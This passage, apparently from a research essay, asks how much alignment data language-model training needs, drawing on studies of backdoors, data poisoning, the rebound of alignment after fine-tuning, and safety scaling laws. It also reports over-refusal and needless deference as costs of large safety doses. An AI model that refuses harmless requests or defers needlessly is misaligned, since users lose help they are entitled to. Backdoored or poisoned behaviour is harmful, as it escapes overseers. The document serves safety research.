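If contrary text is the problem, a developer could try to attach a disposition to a context that pretraining text rarely contains. The chat format is already such a context, because developers mark the beginning and end of each turn with special tokens that hardly ever occur on ordinary web pages. This format could work like a trigger that is present in every conversation. Most of the contrary text in that context would come from post-training, so a larger pretraining corpus would not necessarily require a larger dose.

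Hu and colleagues' backdoor gives this idea some support. None of the poison used the finished agent's conversation format, yet learning that format apparently let the model act on what the poison had taught it. But the demonstrations, which used 32 other chat formats, carried over very poorly, so similar-looking conversations were not enough. The test on base models was also weak, which may explain part of the jump after fine-tuning.

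A short description of the assistant may also act as a trigger. Tice and colleagues tested their finished models with several system prompts, including "You are an AI assistant." The next table shows how that prompt changed the misalignment rate on questions with matching documents.

| Pretraining text | No system prompt | Told it is an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 34.9% | 41.0% |
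| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AI | 13.2% | 12.4% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 26.9% | 26.8% |

The first two rows suggest that the prompt called up what the model had learned about AI systems in pretraining. The prompt made the model trained on ordinary text worse but barely affected the one that had seen little discussion of AI. The difference was larger on questions without matching documents, with rises of about 10 points and 1 point respectively. If this were the whole explanation, the model with extra documents about misaligned AI should also have become worse, but it did not.

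A disposition tied to the format would still face more competition than a backdoor tied to a secret string. The format surrounds every ordinary request in post-training, so any conflicting lesson in those conversations works against the disposition. Eleven safety examples with a secret prefix restored refusals without this competition because the company's other training examples did not contain the prefix.

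The other risk is that the disposition appears only in the format used in training, as Anthropic's researchers suspected of Claude's chat-based safety training. A backdoor is meant to be limited to one context, but a safety disposition that appears only in chat is missing from many of the situations where it is needed.

### Larger models and general principles

In the counting model, *k* would be smaller for larger models because they are more sample-efficient. A rare-trigger backdoor would therefore need fewer poisoned examples. But a disposition whose dose depends mostly on *m* would need almost as many examples as before, because a larger model also learns more from each contrary example. That dose would fall substantially only if the model also got better at working out which text applies to its own situation.

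A model's size can also determine whether the text has any effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, behaved the same after midtraining on 1 million, 5 million or 50 million tokens of alignment text. Midtraining did change the behaviour of the models with 12 billion parameters or more. A developer who tested only the small model might have concluded that the dose was too low, when the model may have been unable to use the text at all.

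Learning a general principle could reduce the dose more than efficiency does. If a disposition covered 1,000 kinds of situation and each needed its own 420,000 tokens, as a separate backdoor might, the total would be 420 million tokens. If the model instead learned one principle that applied to all of them, the dose might be closer to that for a single backdoor. Tice and colleagues' results on questions without matching documents suggest that models can generalize this way, at least between fairly similar situations.

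*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* found a weaker version of this effect. Its models assigned ships to trade routes under a charter with seven rules. The midtraining documents covered all seven, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. On the other two, midtraining raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27B model, so the models could apply rules that fine-tuning had left out, but not reliably. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced midtraining demonstrations of those two rules with the same amount of description, which suggests that the models still benefited from seeing particular cases.

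Principles can therefore reduce the amount of data needed to teach a disposition without reducing it to the amount needed for a backdoor. How much they help probably depends on whether the model can identify new situations where the principle applies, which a count of documents does not measure.

### The elasticity argument

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give another reason why a disposition's dose might have to grow with the corpus. They argue that aligned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour after further fine-tuning, which they call elasticity. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. Rebound means that the further alignment has moved a model from that behaviour, the faster the model returns to it when later training pushes it back.

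Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits, so its compression of a dataset measures how closely it matches that dataset. They consider a large pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset and a tiny third dataset that disturbs the model. According to their theorem, as the third dataset grows, the model's compression of each of the first two changes at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. With 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the match to the alignment data would change roughly 1,000 times as fast as the match to the pretraining data.

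Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the weaker spring stretches further. The size of a dataset plays the part of the spring's stiffness:

size of dataset × change in the model's distance from it ≈ the same for every dataset

Taken at face value, this favours the view that broad safety dispositions need a constant share of the training data. If a developer enlarged the pretraining corpus without adding alignment data, the alignment data would have less influence relative to pretraining. A backdoor with a rare trigger might be much less affected, because pretraining has taught the model so little about what should follow the trigger.

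To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on three datasets and saved three successive versions of each. They then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones (going back) and earlier versions on answers from later ones (going forward). Going back produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were substantial, such as 0.227 against 0.323, but others were negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different answers as training text, so if the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict, going back would produce a lower loss even without a pull towards pretraining.

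The rebound experiments are more convincing. The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The positive and negative examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse after the negative examples. If the negative data had merely overwritten the positive data, one would expect the scores to converge, not to change order. The decline later slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models being close to their pretrained behaviour again.

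They also found a faster initial decline in larger Qwen models and in later checkpoints of TinyLlama, which had seen up to 3 trillion tokens. The TinyLlama comparison is their closest test of whether the pull towards pretraining grows with the corpus. However, the negative examples explicitly taught the opposite behaviour, so it is hard to tell whether the faster decline came from a stronger pull towards pretraining or from a model that learns any new data faster.

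### Objections to elasticity

The theorem's main weakness is that it ignores the order of training. It assumes a model trained on all three datasets pooled, with each weighted in proportion to its size. This makes it a more elaborate version of the counting model, with the same problem. If a few thousand alignment examples had so little weight beside trillions of pretraining tokens, they should hardly have aligned the model.

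The theorem also compares the two datasets only with each other. In its proof, both rates of change shrink as the pretraining dataset grows, so the theorem doesn't imply that a larger corpus makes alignment fade faster in absolute terms. There also appears to be a sign error, because the paper defines its normalised compression rate so that a higher value means better compression, but interprets a rise as worse compression. The theorem as written therefore doesn't establish that the disturbance damages alignment, and the case for elasticity depends on the experiments.

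Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation of their theory is its assumption that probability is distributed over possible texts according to the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution in every dataset. Cost kept them from testing elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment, and they leave open how much data is needed for it to appear.

Other work suggests that data volume is not the only cause of fragile alignment. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that strongly limiting changes to the first few tokens of a reply better preserved safety during fine-tuning. Applying the same limit to every token also kept the model safe, but stopped it from learning the new task properly. The limit doesn't change the amount of pretraining data, so this result suggests that fragility also depends on where in the reply alignment is concentrated. *Continual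 Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts elasticity but argues that some examples trigger it more than others, and that the strongest effect comes from those that differ most from what the aligned model would predict. If so, two fine-tuning sets of the same size could do very different amounts of damage.

The pull was also absent in Tice and colleagues' models, where one might have expected it. These models generally kept their misalignment rates through further harmless training. But their alignment documents were part of the base model's training, so elasticity might have helped preserve the effect instead of removing it.

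Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a rival account in which the rebound depends on the model's current answers, not directly on the volume of pretraining data. Let *S* be the probability of an aligned answer. Let *C*₊ measure how concentrated the model's next-token choices are when its answer is aligned, and *C*₋ the same when it is not. Both equal 1 if the model always makes the same choice. In the simplest version of their formula,

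rebound = −*S* × *C*₊ + (1 − *S*) × *C*₋

Suppose that 90% of answers are aligned and *C*₋ is 0.1. If every aligned answer starts the same way, *C*₊ is 1 and the rebound is −0.89. If the aligned answers are as varied as the misaligned ones, *C*₊ is also 0.1 and the rebound is only −0.08. The rebound can also be positive, so a misaligned model should rebound towards good behaviour.

Their experiments fit both predictions. Models fine-tuned on misaligned answers recovered after a few steps of harmless training, much as safe models lost their safety after training on unsafe answers. They also compared four safety datasets, ranging from refusals with one fixed template to answers in deliberately varied styles. Among equally safe models, those trained on the narrower datasets lost their safety faster, even when the later training used ordinary instructions.

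Huang and colleagues also trained models towards one behaviour, reversed it until the score was back near the starting point, and then repeated the original training. Models with a longer first round relearned the behaviour faster, so they had evidently kept something from the earlier training that the score did not show. Neither counting nor a simple pull towards pretraining explains this effect. In the counting model, a longer history means more tokens on both sides, so new examples should have had less effect.

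The researchers did not measure the forces directly. Their theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and its assumption about how training examples influence each other may not hold at commercial scale. But if the researchers are right about narrow data, a developer could make a safety disposition last longer by varying the examples, without adding more.

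## How much safety data to mix in

Suppose a developer plans to train a model on 15 trillion tokens and wants to include documents about well-behaved AI. The results of Tice and colleagues could justify very different amounts. They got a large effect from 500 million tokens of such documents, which would be 0.003% of the new corpus. But such documents made up about 1% of the training text in their main version, and the same share of the new corpus would be 150 billion tokens, or 300 times as much.

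### Where the 300-fold gap comes from

Only part of this roughly 300-fold gap comes from the difference between constant count and constant share. The main version already used 11 times as much alignment text as the late version, and the new corpus is about 27 times larger than the original one. The table separates these two factors and adds an intermediate case, in which the dose grows with the square root of the corpus.

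| Dose in the original experiment | Same count | Square-root growth (*a* = 0.5) | Same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million tokens, after midtraining | 500 million | 2.6 billion | 13.6 billion |
| 5.5 billion tokens, throughout training | 5.5 billion | 29 billion | 150 billion |

The two original versions did equally well after post-training when given a system prompt, so there is little reason to start from the larger one. That leaves a choice between 500 million and about 14 billion tokens for documents added late.

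Keeping the token count fixed risks adding too little safety data. If the data needed is a constant share of the corpus, 500 million tokens in the new corpus would have the effect of about 18 million in the old one, which is less than any amount Tice and colleagues tested. The shortfall could be hard to notice if the model still did well on questions resembling the documents, but the developer could fix it by adding more documents in another late stage of training.

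Keeping the share of safety data fixed risks wasting text and damaging the model. 150 billion tokens of text would cost only about $75,000, but that is as much text as Olmo 3 7B was trained on in midtraining and its long-document phase combined. Most of it would therefore have to go into pretraining, where mistakes are expensive to undo. If the text covered only the original 2,671 scenarios, each would get about 56 million tokens, and the documents would presumably become very repetitive.

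A developer who has to choose now should probably start with the smaller dose of safety data, place it late in training and test the result. The main reason is that too small a dose is easier to fix than too large a one. Evidence that the number of examples needed is constant is a weaker reason.

### Alignment scaling laws

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a way to measure whether safety becomes harder to achieve as models grow. The paper defines *alignment burden* as the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model from a stated starting point to a fixed safety target. The resource can be safety examples or computing power. Burden can also mean the number of distinct failures that a fixed search finds, or the capability lost in reaching the target. For each kind of risk, Canale models it as

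burden = *b* × (model size)^α

and compares it with a budget that grows in proportion to model size. If α is below 1, safety takes up a shrinking part of the budget, which Canale calls "scaling helps". If α is 1, safety keeps pace, and above 1 the model accumulates "alignment debt". This α describes growth with the size of the *model*, whereas the *a* in the table above describes growth with the size of the *corpus*.

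The first measurement used public data on Pythia text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained to resist adversarial inputs. The compute needed to cut the attack success rate to 10% grew with model size, with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). Larger models needed fewer examples, but each example took more compute to process.

In the second study, Canale corrected four behaviours in Qwen2.5 models with small adapters, which are extra weights trained while the original model stays frozen. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, except for the backdoor, where the largest had 14 billion.

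| Behaviour to correct | α for computing power | Examples needed as models grow | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | Fall roughly in proportion to model size | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as power-seeking | 0.48 | Fall roughly with the square root of model size | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | Fall slightly | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | About the same (128 to 256) | Undetermined |
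| Backdoor, trigger unknown | No estimate | More than 4,096 at four of five sizes | Undetermined |

According to the fitted trend, the largest model needed about one-thirteenth as many examples as the smallest to correct its stated dispositions. The trend may not continue, because α rose with model size and was close to 1 for dispositions at 72 billion parameters. For false answers, the larger models also started much closer to the target. When Canale instead asked how much training would halve each model's own error rate, α rose from 0.09 to 0.57. All three visible behaviours were tested with two-choice questions, so part of the improvement could come from the models learning the question format.

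These results are little help in deciding how much safety text to put in pretraining. Every Qwen run started from a released model and measured the effort needed to repair it. The Pythia models had all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their exponent can't show how the required dose changes with the corpus. The results do support the idea that larger models learn a correction from fewer examples, which would reduce *k* in the power law for dose.

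The backdoor result is also relevant to how a developer spends a safety budget. A few hundred safety examples were enough when half of them contained the trigger, while 4,096 without it usually failed. Covering the right context mattered far more than volume. (The comparison has an unusual feature, though: the backdoor was in a frozen adapter, so safety training could counteract it but not edit it.)

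### An experiment on dose

Researchers would have to vary corpus size and model size independently to tell whether the alignment data needed is a fixed number of tokens or a fixed share of the corpus. They could train models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on both 50 billion and 500 billion tokens of ordinary text. To each of the four combinations, they could add 0, 5 million, 50 million, 500 million or 5 billion tokens of alignment documents, placed the same way in every run. Training three seeds for each combination and amount would take 60 runs.

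Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train one 6.9B model on 550 billion tokens. Scaled from that figure, the 60 runs would take roughly 340,000 hours and cost about $600,000 before post-training. A cheaper version would use checkpoints from different points in one open model's pretraining and give each the same doses at the same learning rate, as Souly and colleagues did with their poisoned batches, but it would answer the question only for documents added late.

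The tests should include kinds of situations that the documents don't cover. If the documents cover shutdown and deception, the tests could include sabotage of research and misuse of a company's money, in both long tasks with tools and short questions. Canale's protocol also limits over-refusal and lost capability, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything. OpenAI's results make it a serious possibility that some of the effect comes merely from drawing attention to the topic. A few runs with documents about *misaligned* AI would show how much.

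Researchers should measure the main result after full post-training, because a dose that looks sufficient halfway through may not be sufficient at the end. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared released versions of Olmo 3 7B from each stage. On one benchmark, the base model gave unsafe answers 35.4% of the time. The Instruct version did so 4.8% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% of the time at the end of post-training.

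If the model can reason before answering, the tests should cover answers with and without reasoning. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, reports that attacks succeeded on 12.1% of 224 adversarial prompts when the model answered directly and 33.9% when it reasoned first. For another model, GLM-5.1, reasoning lowered the rate from 66.1% to 40.6%.

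The researchers should then fine-tune one copy of each finished model on harmless examples and another on examples that conflict with the documents, and repeat the tests on both. The dose needed to preserve good behaviour through fine-tuning might grow with the corpus, even if the dose needed to produce it stays constant.

### How the results would separate the hypotheses

The next table shows possible results for the 7B model. **All the numbers are invented.** Each is the share of test scenarios in which the model chooses a misaligned action after post-training.

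| Alignment text | 50 billion tokens of other text | 500 billion, if constant count holds | 500 billion, if constant share holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 million tokens | 36% | 36% | 39% |
| 50 million tokens | 25% | 25% | 36% |
| 500 million tokens | 14% | 14% | 25% |
| 5 billion tokens | 10% | 10% | 14% |

Suppose the target is 25%, and the model needs 50 million tokens of alignment text to reach it on the smaller corpus. If it needs the same amount on the larger corpus, *a* is 0. If it needs 500 million, *a* is 1, because the dose has grown as fast as the corpus. If it needs about 160 million, *a* is about 0.5.

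Growing the model and the corpus together could hide the effect of corpus size. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that constant share holds and that the 1B model needs 500 million tokens on the smaller corpus, while the 7B model needs 500 million on the larger one. Comparing only these two results would suggest that the dose is constant, although the 7B model needs ten times as much on the larger corpus as on the smaller one.

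The design would give only a rough estimate of *a*. If the corpora differ tenfold in size, a twofold error in the ratio of the two required doses would change the estimate by 0.3. That is accurate enough to tell 0 from 1, but not to rule out slow growth. In an extrapolation to 15 trillion tokens, an error of 0.3 would change the recommended dose by a factor of nearly 3, which is much smaller than the present 27-fold uncertainty.

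Extrapolation could also underestimate the dose needed for larger corpora. Canale proves that if a burden is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a fit to small models underestimates its growth in large ones. The same mathematics applies to corpora under the counting model, where the dose is a constant plus a part proportional to corpus size. A dose that looked flat up to 500 billion tokens could therefore start growing beyond that point. Training the 1B model on 5 trillion tokens would test this and take about 26,000 H100 hours per run.

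Researchers can also test a fitted law by predicting the result of a larger run before training it. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) did this for classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect safety problems. Across 20 base models, the classifiers' error fell with more labelled examples until it reached a floor, which was lower for larger models. Laws fitted to the smaller models predicted the error for a larger one. If alignment documents have a similar floor, adding more beyond a certain dose would not help, whatever the value of *a*.

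### Safety data in published recipes

The table shows how much safety data one developer used in post-training its Olmo 3 models. The figures for the Instruct version come from Tice and colleagues, and those for the Think version, which reasons before answering, come from Ettinger and colleagues.

| Training set | Safety examples | All examples | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | about 150,000 | 2.15 million | 7.0% |
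| Think 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 89,642 | 2.27 million | 4.0% |
| Think 32B, supervised fine-tuning | 86,224 | 2.25 million | 3.8% |
| Think, preference optimisation | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |

The Allen Institute did not increase the dose with model size, and the 32B model received slightly fewer safety examples than the 7B model. The institute was choosing a shared mixture, so this doesn't show that both models need the same amount. The reinforcement learning set for Think had roughly 100,000 prompts on maths, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category. The 7B model's score on the institute's safety tests still rose from 67.7 to 70.7 during reinforcement learning.

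The safety conversations in the Instruct data are a very small share of all training. Two passes through the full set come to about 4 billion tokens, or roughly 900 per conversation. At that length, the 150,000 safety conversations would contain about 140 million tokens, equal to 0.002% of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining text. This is close to the 0.003% that looked small at the start of this section, yet it helped produce a model that refuses most harmful requests. It works at least partly because it comes late and makes up 7% of its own stage. But most of this data concerns misuse by users, so we can't conclude from it that the same amount would teach a model to behave well when carrying out its own tasks.

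The clearest figures for pretraining and midtraining come from research models rather than commercial products, and range from a few million tokens about animal welfare to the 100 billion rewritten tokens in SafeLM.

### Spending on placement, order and variety

Changing when safety data appears in training can often help more than adding more of it. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, had base models generate roughly 200 million tokens of their own training data from a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. For each prompt, the model set out the user's goal, the relevant knowledge and the possible consequences, then reasoned to an answer.

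Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on the reasoning examples resulted in an attack success rate of 22.8%, the same as after standard fine-tuning. The rate was 7.5% when the same examples were used for midtraining. The researchers also compared their full dataset with two larger ones from earlier work, using about 10,000 fine-tuning examples afterwards.

| Data used before fine-tuning Qwen3-4B | Tokens | Attack success, half the fine-tuning data on safety | Attack success, no safety data in fine-tuning |
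|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| From *Safety Pretraining* | about 2.7 billion | 7.7% | 17.3% |
| From *Alignment Pretraining* | about 1.3 billion | 7.3% | 14.5% |
| From Zhao and colleagues | about 200 million | 5.5% | 7.6% |

The smallest dataset gave the best results, but the comparison favoured it. The fine-tuning examples used the same reasoning structure as Zhao and colleagues' midtraining data, and the tests were harmful requests, which are not the subject of the *Alignment Pretraining* documents. The results are therefore stronger evidence for making earlier and later data consistent than for using this dataset. In the same model, leaving safety out of reinforcement learning reduced safety by 1.4 points after midtraining and by 13.2 points without midtraining.

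Tice and colleagues' post-training lacked this consistency, so a developer using their documents could use part of the budget for fine-tuning conversations about deception and power-seeking by AI systems. Li and colleagues got much better results by combining documents with matching fine-tuning, which suggests that this would be worthwhile.

Order within a stage can matter too. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 45,175 preference pairs. Standard preference optimisation on all the pairs left a harmful response rate of 58.5% on tests unlike the training data. Introducing the data in stages lowered the rate to 24.4% with half the pairs and 23.2% with all of them. The change of method therefore cut the rate by more than 30 percentage points, and doubling the data cut it by about one more.

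It is harder to estimate what adding variety would require. Some developers already try to add it with little effort. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes NVIDIA's use of several refusal strategies, and *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses templates to produce safety data in many languages. With alignment documents, a developer could use 500 million tokens to cover ten times as many scenarios as Tice and colleagues did, at about 19,000 tokens each. Much of their text on each scenario may have been redundant, so the wider set might generalise better without any extra training. Testing this would be a useful addition to the dose experiment.

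### Costs that limit the dose

Safety data in post-training doesn't always reduce general ability. When Ettinger and colleagues added up to 100,000 safety examples to a base mixture of 100,000 other examples, the average score on nine tests rose from 39.2 to 40.9. A coding score fell from 35.4 to 31.7, but adding multilingual data lowered it even more. *Tulu 3* (2024), on an earlier model from the same institute, reports that removing the safety data left most other skills about the same. Alignment documents in pretraining seem riskier, since they lowered the scores of Tice and colleagues' models by up to 4 points on average.

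Over-refusal often sets a stricter limit. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) varied the share of refusals in fine-tuning data. The table shows the results for ALLaM, an Arabic model.

| Refusals in the fine-tuning data | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No further fine-tuning | 86.2% | 19.4% |
| 5% | 92.3% | 16.5% |
| 20% | 94.7% | 25.8% |
| 30% | 94.7% | 28.1% |

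Raising the share of safety data from 5% to 30% improved safety by 2.4 points but raised refusals of harmless requests by 11.6 points. The 5% run also presented its harmless examples first, so order may explain part of the difference. In other models, even a small share caused a larger increase in refusals of harmless requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a 5% share raised refusals of harmful requests from 70% to 92% and of harmless ones from 8% to 19%.

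Zhao and colleagues found the same conflict in midtraining. They kept the total data fixed and varied the share of harmful prompts. When all the prompts were harmful, attacks never succeeded, but over-refusal rose sharply and general ability fell. A share of 25% gave the best balance.

Too large a dose of documents about AI behaviour might make a model needlessly deferential, so that it stops to ask permission for every routine step. Tice and colleagues' two-choice questions would not detect this. Before deciding that a larger dose was better, a developer would need to test the model on ordinary tasks that it should complete without asking.
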